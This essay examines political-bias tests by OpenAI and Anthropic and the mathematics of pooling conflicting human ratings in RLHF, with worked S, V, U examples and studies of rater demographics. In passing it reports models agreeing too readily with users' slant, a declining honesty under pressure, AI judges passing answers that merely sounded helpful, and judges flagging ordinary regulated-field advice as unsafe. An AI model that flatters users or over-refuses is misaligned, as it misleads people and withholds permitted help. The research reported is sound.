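OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization". A language model scores the replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason.

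OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models stayed mostly objective on neutral questions but less so on charged ones, and charged liberal questions pulled them further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. A left-leaning slant could explain this difference, but so could a tendency to agree too readily with liberal users.

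The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats two sides alike, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A Claude model then judges whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. Separate measures record refusals and how often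 responses acknowledge opposing views.

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The ranking at the top means little because the gaps are small and different companies' models ran with different settings. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mostly from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position.

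So the improvement was largely in how willingly the model writes for either side, and Anthropic also reported that the same model's honesty under pressure declined.

People disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's human graders agreed with each other on 85% of pairs in a similar exercise. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92%, so the automated grading is consistent, though not necessarily correct. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces some of the remaining disagreement to different standards. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

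Edwards (2025) makes a related criticism in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, arguing that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mainly measures how the model talks. That seems right, although how a model talks is worth measuring, because a chatbot that announces its views on abortion is a nuisance even if everything else it writes is accurate. Still, a high score on either company's test is not evidence that a model is truth-seeking in the order's sense.

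### When the two demands conflict

The demands agree on many questions. A model that changed the race of a historical figure for the sake of diversity would breach both principles. The order's supporters have this sort of case in mind, and they see neutrality as a way to protect truth. The order describes DEI as a source of "suppression or distortion of factual information", and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its claim that the government has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy "to ideological agendas". The demands also don't conflict on a pure question of value, such as whether the state should ever execute murderers, because there is no fact for the model to suppress and it can set out the main positions fairly.

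Truthfulness and political neutrality can conflict when a factual question has become partisan. Human activity is warming the climate, and saying so will please one American party more than the other. Many environmentalists on the left, in turn, may not want to hear that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. A model can state both facts and remain neutral if neutrality only means not distorting the evidence, but if it means giving both sides equally good support, the model has to overstate one case or understate the other.

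Both companies try to avoid this by limiting where balance applies. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and doesn't count factual disagreement as dismissing the user. Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay accurate on every topic. These rules are sensible and put truth first. But someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and where a consensus exists, and the PRISM participants who wanted experts would disagree about that with those who wanted all sides.

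Some prompts in Anthropic's test ask what research supports a position. If the evidence is much stronger on one side, an accurate model will give a stronger response for that side, and a grader that checks for similarly strong evidence in both responses may mark it down. Requests for a persuasive essay cause less trouble because the reader knows that the essay argues a case.

Wording raises the same problem on a smaller scale. One of OpenAI's mildly conservative prompts asks about the biggest costs of "an open US border with Mexico". A truthful model might object that the border has checkpoints and patrols. The user may reply that "open" was a fair description of lax enforcement. Whether the correction fixes an error or dismisses a viewpoint depends on what the user meant.

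Critics of the order doubt that the government should settle such questions. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicts that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. In *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury says that anything the administration dislikes goes into a "pejorative pile of woke", and another critic calls pure objectivity "a fantasy". Nobody can be perfectly objective, but a model can still be more or less accurate, so a buyer can reasonably ask for more accuracy.

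Chowdhury's objection is harder to answer. The order names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the right, so a supplier has a reason to watch for left-wing slant more closely than right-wing slant. An administration is also a party to political controversies and has an interest in how a model describes its record. An official who can end a contract can make a supplier cautious without saying anything false. This weakens a possible defense of the order, that the president is elected and that Coyne would give decisions on political controversy to a body with public authority.

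The order does not formally apply to private customers. A company could keep the same weights for everyone and give federal users separate standing instructions. The budget office's guidance mentions customisable instructions as a control that agencies may ask about. If the company instead changed the weights for everyone because maintaining one version is cheaper, the government's idea of neutrality would also shape the answers the public receives.

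## What averaging does to two groups that disagree

One premise of the argument against a single aligned model is that one score pooled from everyone's judgments cannot preserve conflicting demands. A small example shows how pooling affects such demands.

Suppose a user asks a contested question and the model can answer in three ways. Answer S states the expert consensus and cites sources. Answer V sets out all the views side by side. Answer U bluntly asserts an unpopular view. From best to worst, 55% of raters rank the answers S, V, U, while the other 45%, who distrust official sources, rank them V, U, S. The percentages are hypothetical, though some PRISM participants asked for each kind of answer.

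Each rater compares every pair and always picks the answer they rank higher. S beats V by 55 to 45 and beats U by the same margin, while V beats U unanimously. The developer fits Bradley-Terry scores to these choices. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the developer can set U's score to 0. The best fit gives S about 0.99 and V about 1.52, which puts V first even though a majority prefers S to V.

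| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| S over V | 55% | 37% |
| S over U | 55% | 73% |
| V over U | 100% | 82% |

No three scores could match these votes. A 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, so S would have to score 0.20 above both V and U. V and U would then have equal scores, yet every rater prefers V to U. The best fit has some error on all three pairs, and it scores V above S even though the majority prefers S.

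### Why the compromise comes first

An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. S has a Borda score of 0.55 because 55% of people prefer it to V and 55% prefer it to U. V has 0.725, the average of 45% and 100%, and U has 0.225. Under Bradley-Terry training, the fitted scores provably rank answers in the order of their Borda scores if the data fully cover every pair and the reward model can give each answer any score.

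The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to one answer's score brings no improvement. Calculus shows that this happens only when the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}}$$

In the example, the fit predicts that V wins 63% of the time against S and 82% against U, which averages 72.5%, as it should. If we also count each answer as tying with itself, every answer is compared with the same set, so the right-hand side rises whenever $r_y$ does. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore always has a higher fitted score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.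 The theorem also covers the implicit scores in direct preference optimisation.

Borda scores favour answers that few people dislike. V is nobody's last choice, and many people would call it a fair compromise. Critics of the rule say it rewards blandness. V could also mislead on a question such as vaccine safety. A developer might still want V, but under this training formula V would win without anyone discussing whether it should.

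The result also depends on how common U is, even though nobody ranks it first. Without U in the comparisons, S beats V by 55 to 45. If S and V are equally common among the sampled answers, V wins once U makes up more than 10% of them. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so a few extra copies of U could change the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

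This sensitivity shows up in real opinions. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated how three political groups would score the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons was enough to alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

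Borda voting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With 100 raters, 36 of the 55 in the majority could move S to first place by falsely reporting that U is better than V. Raters who know nothing about the training method are unlikely to try this, but an organised group might.

### Majority votes and harder training

Many developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before training. S then has two wins, V has one and U has none, so S comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many majority contests they win. The result matches the majority's preference for S over V, but 45% of people get their last choice. S would come first whether the majority were 51% or 99%.

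Neither ranking requires a model to drop the losing answers entirely. It could give V most often and S or U some of the time. How often it gives each answer depends on how hard the developer trains it, which Halpern and colleagues measure by the tilt strength, the inverse of the drift penalty $\beta$.

Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time and the developer uses the fitted scores. At tilt strength 1, V's share rises to 55%, with S at 33% and U at 12%. At strength 5, V's share is 93%, S's is under 7%, and U appears about once in 2,000 replies. The raters and their scores haven't changed, so harder training alone has almost removed U, the answer that 55% of the raters ranked first.

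### What a 55% win rate hides

The 55% win for S over V would look the same if everyone were wavering instead of divided into two firm camps, as with the 70–30 split over wine. Choosing S overrules 45% of a divided population, but hardly anyone would mind if everyone were wavering.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident when raters disagree. They trained models on each of their two collections of ratings, once with majority verdicts and once with every rater's label, and measured the probability each model gave that its higher-scored answer would be preferred. In the first collection, the model trained on majority verdicts gave an average probability of 79% when raters agreed and 80% when they conflicted. Training on every label lowered these figures to 67% and 66% but left them nearly equal. In the second collection, the probabilities were only slightly lower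 when raters conflicted.

The team also tested how well a small gap in scores identifies a conflict. Given one pair of answers that divides raters and one that doesn't, guessing would pick the divisive pair half the time. The Bradley-Terry models picked it 44% to 49% of the time. Reward models that output a range of scores for each answer, trained to match the spread of the ratings, picked it 58% to 65% of the time, and most predicted preferences about as well as the ordinary models. A developer relying on them would still miss many conflicts.

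AI judges also failed to reflect disagreement among raters. In the first collection, a language model acting as judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When raters disagreed about a pair in which one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge favoured the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaces raters with such a judge may settle disputes over guardrails without knowing they exist.

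### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. In the example, it is the rater's camp, but it could also be the rater's instructions or a lapse of attention. If a developer merges Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness ratings and drops the label for which question the worker was answering, that question becomes hidden context.

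Hidden context does little harm when it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Under mild conditions on that noise, the fitted scores still rank answers by their average value to raters. The ranking can go wrong when an answer matters far more to some people than to others.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, is clutter to richer students, who provide most of the feedback. Suppose 80% of students lose one point of value from seeing it and 20% gain ten. Students gain 1.2 points on average, but 80% of raters choose the reply without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

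More ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve this. In the S, V, U example, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, and the minority values U at 0.5. If the majority values V at 0.5, V's average value is 0.725, higher than S's 0.55. If the majority values V at only 0.1, V's average drops to 0.505 and S is better. Each rater ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so their choices would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that uses only such choices can always find the answer with the highest average value.

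Counting how strongly people hold their preferences helps the low-income students, but it also gives extra weight to fanatics. According to the paper, catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### The best average, and why it needs to know who rated what

Shirali and colleagues nonetheless argue that the average is the natural target for a single model that can't tell its users apart, partly because choices depend only on the gaps between a person's scores. Adding ten to all of one group's scores therefore shouldn't change which answer is best overall, and with an average it doesn't, because every answer's average rises by the same amount. The same is true of a weighted average, but they think weighting people unequally needs a strong justification, such as making up for existing disadvantage.

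The usual training can fall far short of this target. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but training favours medium ones because they have the highest Borda score, even though no group strongly prefers them.

Shirali and colleagues assume that people choose somewhat randomly, and more reliably when the difference matters more to them. Under that assumption, choices partly reflect how strongly people feel, but in anonymous data a weak preference can look the same as disagreement between people. Linking two ratings by the same person helps to tell them apart. If a developer asks each rater to compare S with V twice, 55% pick S both times when raters form two firm camps, but only about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) do when everyone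 is wavering and answers afresh. People may repeat an answer because they remember it, but their choices on related pairs also provide information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is.

We can recover the average if one person from each group rates every pair. The odds that they all pick S rather than all pick V are the product of the groups' separate odds, and each group's log-odds equal its score gap. The log of the combined odds is therefore the sum of the gaps, from which we can calculate the average. Shirali and colleagues turned this into a training method that keeps only the unanimous cases. They tested it on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and three simulated groups who preferred different lengths. The reward model's agreement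 with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

The method wastes a lot of data. The paper proves that with more than three groups, any method that trains a model directly from ratings in this way and reliably finds the best average must discard every case of disagreement. A developer can avoid this waste by training a reward model for each group and averaging their scores, but this costs more. The developer needs to know who the raters are only during training. Afterwards, one model answers everybody and doesn't need information about which group a user belongs to.

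The approach treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling. Someone who always chooses British spelling but barely cares about it would seem to care as much as someone who needs the information about grants. A developer who adopts the average has to accept this measure of strength of feeling or find a better one.

### How much value can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss from imperfect information. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means training might deliver only half of the possible value.

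They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a number $k$ describes how closely choices follow these values. At $k=5$, a rater comparing an answer worth 1 with one worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. At $k=5$ this is about 2.5.

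The bound comes from a population with a small, intense minority. Suppose about 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority almost always choose the special answer, and the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time. At $k=5$ these effects cancel and every comparison comes out 50–50, so the data can't be used to tell which answer is special, even though its average value is 2.5 times that of any other. Choosing a different answer lowers the average value by only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large distortion doesn't necessarily mean that people are much worse off.

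Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half the time against any other mix, as in a game where two players each submit an answer and the raters pick the winner, rather than giving each answer a score. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, every answer loses to one of the others, so the method divides the model's replies among all three. Individual scores can't represent such a cycle because they always put the answers in one order.

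For ordinary RLHF without a drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 6.4 at $k=5$. With a limit on drift, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers with one that the starting model almost never gives. The scores then reflect performance against that rare answer and may wrongly rank the answers the model does give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. Developers often collect answers from a version of the model they are training, so the exponential result may apply only in unusual cases.

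In the S, V, U example, however, S beats both V and U by 55 to 45, so Nash learning without a drift penalty always picks S, the last choice of 45% of people. Ordinary RLHF would mostly have given those people V, their first choice. A method can have the best worst-case guarantee for average value and still serve a particular group badly.

### Helping the group that does worst

A developer could instead try to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose this rule, following what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. They compare the model it produces with one trained for a particular group alone, and prove that the group's shortfall is at least

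$$C\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-w)}{\beta^2}$$

where $w$ is the group's share of the ratings and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. The constant $C$ depends on the features of the answers that the reward model uses. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is how much further this group's choices lie from those of some reference group than any other group's choices do. The shortfall therefore has a higher floor for small groups with unusual preferences.

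The proof assumes that each group's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that $\varepsilon$ is positive. The word "impossibility" is also slightly too strong. If two groups' ideal models differ and the program has no information about who is asking, no single model can match both ideals, whatever rule produced it. The theorem also shows that pooling preferences into one score causes a shortfall of at least a certain size, but part of that shortfall would remain under the worst-off rule.

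The proposed method first sorts raters into groups. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it. After that, it trains one language model, at each step improving the result for whichever group is doing worst.

The team tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy for it fell to 42%, below chance, while accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%. In one comparison, the minority preferred answers from the method that optimizes for the worst-off group to the starting model's answers 60% of the time, against 45% for ordinary RLHF at ten to one. The majority's figures were 57.5%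 and 55%, so it did no worse under the worst-off-group method in that test.

One model can't always satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. Those preferences are easy to combine. It is harder to find an answer that satisfies both someone who wants the expert consensus stated outright and someone who rejects the experts.

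In the S, V, U example, suppose each group values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.5 and its last at 0. Ignoring the drift penalty, the worst-off rule gives V two-thirds of the time and S one-third, which is worth two-thirds of a point to each group. That seems a reasonable compromise between groups of 55% and 45%. But the mix would be the same if the second group were 1% of users, because the rule doesn't depend on group size. A developer would have to decide which groups deserve that protection, and would presumably not extend it to people who want the model to call vaccines unsafe.

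Applying the rule also requires knowing which group is worse off, and comparisons don't show this. Adding ten to all of one group's scores leaves its choices unchanged but makes the group look well off, so the method gives it no weight. For this reason, Shirali and colleagues rule out the worst-off target when the data consist only of comparisons. A developer could avoid the problem by fixing a common zero, such as the value of the starting model's answers, but that is an extra judgment about fairness.

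### When a model overrules everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have any score. Under this assumption, training respects unanimous preferences, so V always scores above U. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. As a result, it can fail to score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the first.

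*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates the constraint with a simple example that also applies to S, V and U. Suppose the only feature is distance from the expert consensus, with S at 0, V at 1 and U at 2. A linear score multiplies this feature by one weight, so it can rank the answers S, V, U or U, V, S, but it can never put V first, whatever the raters prefer.

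Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the pooled score can rank answer A above answer B when every rater prefers B. This can happen even if a linear score could express each rater's own ranking. The result holds for Bradley-Terry training and for a broad family of similar methods.

A variant of the first case in their proof shows how this happens. Suppose the features are bluntness and sourcing. Sixty per cent of raters want blunt answers, 40% want gentle ones, and all of them use better sourcing to break ties.

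| Answer | Bluntness | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C because the two are equally gentle and D has slightly better sourcing. In all the other pairs, the blunter answer wins by 60 to 40, however much blunter it is. A score based on bluntness alone would predict a much bigger win for A over C than for A over B. The blunt answers also have better sourcing, so the fit can reduce that error by giving sourcing a negative weight. The best weights are about 0.20 for bluntness and −0.10 for sourcing. The reward model therefore penalises sourcing, which every rater values, and scores C higher than D.

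The reversal between C and D is tiny, and the theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common or serious they are. Most reward models also adjust their features during training instead of keeping them fixed. However, more flexible scores may not fix the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found the same failure when scores are polynomials of limited degree. The failure disappeared when the comparisons evenly covered all directions of difference between answers, but training could still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. The S, V, U example shows that this contradiction can occur even when scores are unrestricted, since majorities support the order S, V, U but training puts V first.

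Other rules do better with the same kind of linear score. Ge and colleagues designed one that fills the ranking from the top, giving priority to answers with many majority wins and never placing an answer above one that everybody prefers. Any linear rule that uses only majority verdicts will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Their rule works only if a linear score can express at least one acceptable ranking. For other cases, Nasipuri and colleagues look for the smallest corrections to individual scores that satisfy unanimous and majority preferences. Such corrections can't help with new answers, so they also designed a version that limits how often the linear score itself violates these preferences. On one real dataset, this version had 16% fewer violations than Bradley-Terry training.

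### A score, a model or a method

These results are often cited together as proof that one model can't serve people who disagree, but they limit different things.

| Result | What it limits | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No set of scores matches the votes on S, V and U | A single score | Training on pairwise preferences, or keeping several scores |
| A distinctive group falls short of its own ideal model | A single score, and partly any single model | Several scores help, but some shortfall remains if users look alike |
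| Training ranks answers by Borda score | Bradley-Terry training | A different way of combining ratings |
| The majority's favourite takes everything | Majority verdicts, and Nash learning without a drift penalty | Borda scores, averages or the worst-off rule |
| A linear score contradicts a unanimous preference | A family of training methods | The Ge rule, or more balanced comparisons |
| Value lost grows exponentially under a drift limit | RLHF and direct preference optimisation | Nash learning |
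| Anonymous choices don't reveal the best average | Any method that uses such data | Linking ratings by the same person |

The premise about pooling is therefore right about a single score, which can't preserve the two camps' opposed preferences. For a single model, the firm limit is much simpler than any of these theorems. If members of both groups send exactly the same prompt, and nothing else reveals who they are, the model must draw its answer from the same mix for everyone. Suppose it gives S with probability $s$ and V with probability $v$. The share of people who get their first choice is then

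$$0.55s + 0.45v$$

This can't exceed 55% with any training method or data. But if users say whether they want the expert view or all sides, the model can tell the groups apart and give everyone their first choice with the same weights.

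## What changes when a different group gives the ratings

In the example with answers S, V and U, the raters formed two camps, and everyone in a camp ranked the answers the same way. Developers rarely know which camp a person belongs to, but they do know people's age, gender or country, and they tend to recruit by those traits when they want a wider range of views in the training data. Several studies have tested how much difference this makes. Their evidence is more direct for guardrails than for truthfulness, because none of them trained a model on one group's judgments of what is true.

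### How far groups differ on the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer.

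The answers came from a small open model without safety training. The team sometimes told it to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so that raters would see a wide range of answers. In response to a prompt about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", the model produced an answer that treated the premise as true and gave their schooling as the cause.

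The paper reports that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. The regression merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree, and estimated that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times those of a comparable woman. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would.

Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants'. The team estimated 70 such coefficients across the five scales. Seven were significant at about the 1% level, and chance alone would produce roughly one, so most of those seven differences are probably real.

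Neither raters' politics nor their ethnicity had a detectable effect on toxicity ratings, and Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five scales. Germany and the United States are both rich and Western, so their similarity is weak evidence about countries in general, but it counts against assuming that people in each country have their own view of what is toxic.

### What models learned from one group

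The team then used direct preference optimisation to train seven "uncensored" open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. On average, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

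Ali and colleagues describe these as improvements of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. That unit suits emotional awareness, because each answer either counted as emotionally aware or didn't. Toxicity was scored on a continuous scale, so 0.035 is only a small change in the score.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave all these scores. For toxicity, its instructions cast it as "a fairness and safety researcher". Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. A 15% error rate is larger than the gaps between groups, but random errors would affect both models in a comparison about equally. The greater worry is that its scoring may be systematically closer to one group's idea of a good answer than to the other's.

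"Better" therefore means better according to one AI model. The team did not ask the groups whether they preferred the models trained on their own ratings. This matters most for emotional awareness. Conservative and Black participants saw more of it in the same answers than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. More generous rating can't explain this by itself, because training uses only which of two answers a rater scored higher. The models' answers may really have shown less emotional awareness, or GPT-4o-mini's scores may have been closer to the judgments of liberal and White participants.

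A different AI judge might have given different scores. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several judges and found that they disagreed strongly about what makes an answer safe. Anthropic's Haiku, for example, marked most answers in one category as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields.

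*StereoTales* (2026) found a different pattern when people and language models rated how harmful 1,580 associations were. On a typical item, the AI raters agreed with one another more than the people did, and most of the variation between model families came from some being stricter overall. A uniformly strict judge would still rank two trained models correctly. But if AI judges differ mainly in strictness, a panel of them wouldn't restore the disagreement that a single judge leaves out.

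A low toxicity score also doesn't show that a model is helpful, because a model could get one by refusing to answer. The team collected helpfulness ratings but didn't score the trained models on helpfulness. Models trained to reduce toxicity did gain 0.068 in emotional awareness, which suggests they were doing more than refusing. But that gain doesn't show whether their answers were any less "watered down" than the ones a PRISM participant complained about.

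### Why the method mattered more than the group

How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings it used. The team trained models on five versions of everyone's toxicity ratings and compared each model with the untrained one.

| What the team did with the ratings of an answer | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged them and rounded | 0.229 |
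| Took the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Kept only the first rater's | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between training on women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

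The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples as keeping one verdict per answer, but the extra examples can't be the main reason this method succeeded, because averaging leaves one number per answer and did almost as well. But averaging is a form of pooling too. Preserving some information about how far raters leaned each way seems to be what helped, whether or not the data recorded who they were.

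The majority vote was also unusually poor because each answer had only three raters choosing among five options. All three could easily choose differently, and the team broke ties at random. If the ratings were "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", the average would round to "neutral", while the vote would pick one of the three at random. This may be why majority voting did scarcely better than using a single rater. With 100 raters per answer, majority voting would rarely depend on chance, and its disadvantage might be smaller. The unanimous version did worst partly because it had few answers left to learn from.

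Other technical choices also mattered. Training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 22% more than training on ratings reduced to yes or no. When the team trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation cut toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO cut it by only 0.020. A developer could lose far more through such choices than they gained by recruiting a perfectly balanced set of raters. All these effects were measured in uncensored models, which started with a lot of toxicity to remove.

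### Choosing one model for everybody

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to ask which of its 21 models different people would choose, without training new ones. The models date from 2023, so which one won matters less now than how much the ranking changed from one group to another.

A method related to Google's PageRank ranked the models, giving more credit for beating a strong rival than a weak one. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also changed with the topic of conversation. The small open model Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics and much less well when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

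These are the largest moves among many models and regions, so some of them are probably due to chance. Random samples of only 100 people were enough to change the order of the top ten. Participants also gave lower ratings to refusals, and slightly lower ratings to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." However, these phrases, refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

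A larger study with newer models found smaller shifts, mostly by age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two of 28 anonymous models side by side and choose between them. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to this kind of sample, but one of their results favours a single model, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on all five criteria.

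Rankings exaggerate differences between models that are nearly tied, as many of the lower-ranked ones were. Small groups add more noise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later release of the same votes, restricted to 15 models. It had 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group but only 1,392 from the smallest, or about 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models.

Developers also learn little about guardrails from overall preferences. Petrova and colleagues asked participants which model was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when participants picked an overall winner. Participants had chosen their own topics, and many conversations presumably never involved a guardrail. A developer who wants to know what older people think of refusals has to show them examples.

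### How a good average can hide a loss

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for a whole population. They drew people at random from the American sample, chose the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how the rest of the sample had rated it. They repeated this with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with panels of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

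Small panels picked a model that people liked less more often than large ones did. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave others worse off. A panel of men did worse for the American sample as a whole than a mixed panel of the same size. White panels appeared to do better than representative panels of the same size when judged by the whole population's average satisfaction, but people who weren't White were worse off.

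An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of users are White, and two models would receive these average ratings out of 100:

| | White users | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 71 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 |

On average, a panel of 100 White people rates A ten points above B, so it picks A almost every time. A representative panel rates A only one point higher on average, so chance differences in who is on the panel will often lead it to pick B. If representative panels pick A 60% of the time, the population's average satisfaction is 70.6, compared with 71 under the White panels. For users who aren't White, average satisfaction is 58 under the representative panels and 50 under the White ones.

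The White panels do better on average because they are more consistent, which is because they leave out the people who dislike A. Anyone who looked only at the last column of the table would conclude that diversity had made the decision worse. Reporting the other columns too would prevent this mistake. A developer would still have to decide whether one extra point on average justifies a loss of 20 points for three users in ten. The rule that protects the worst-off group would choose B.

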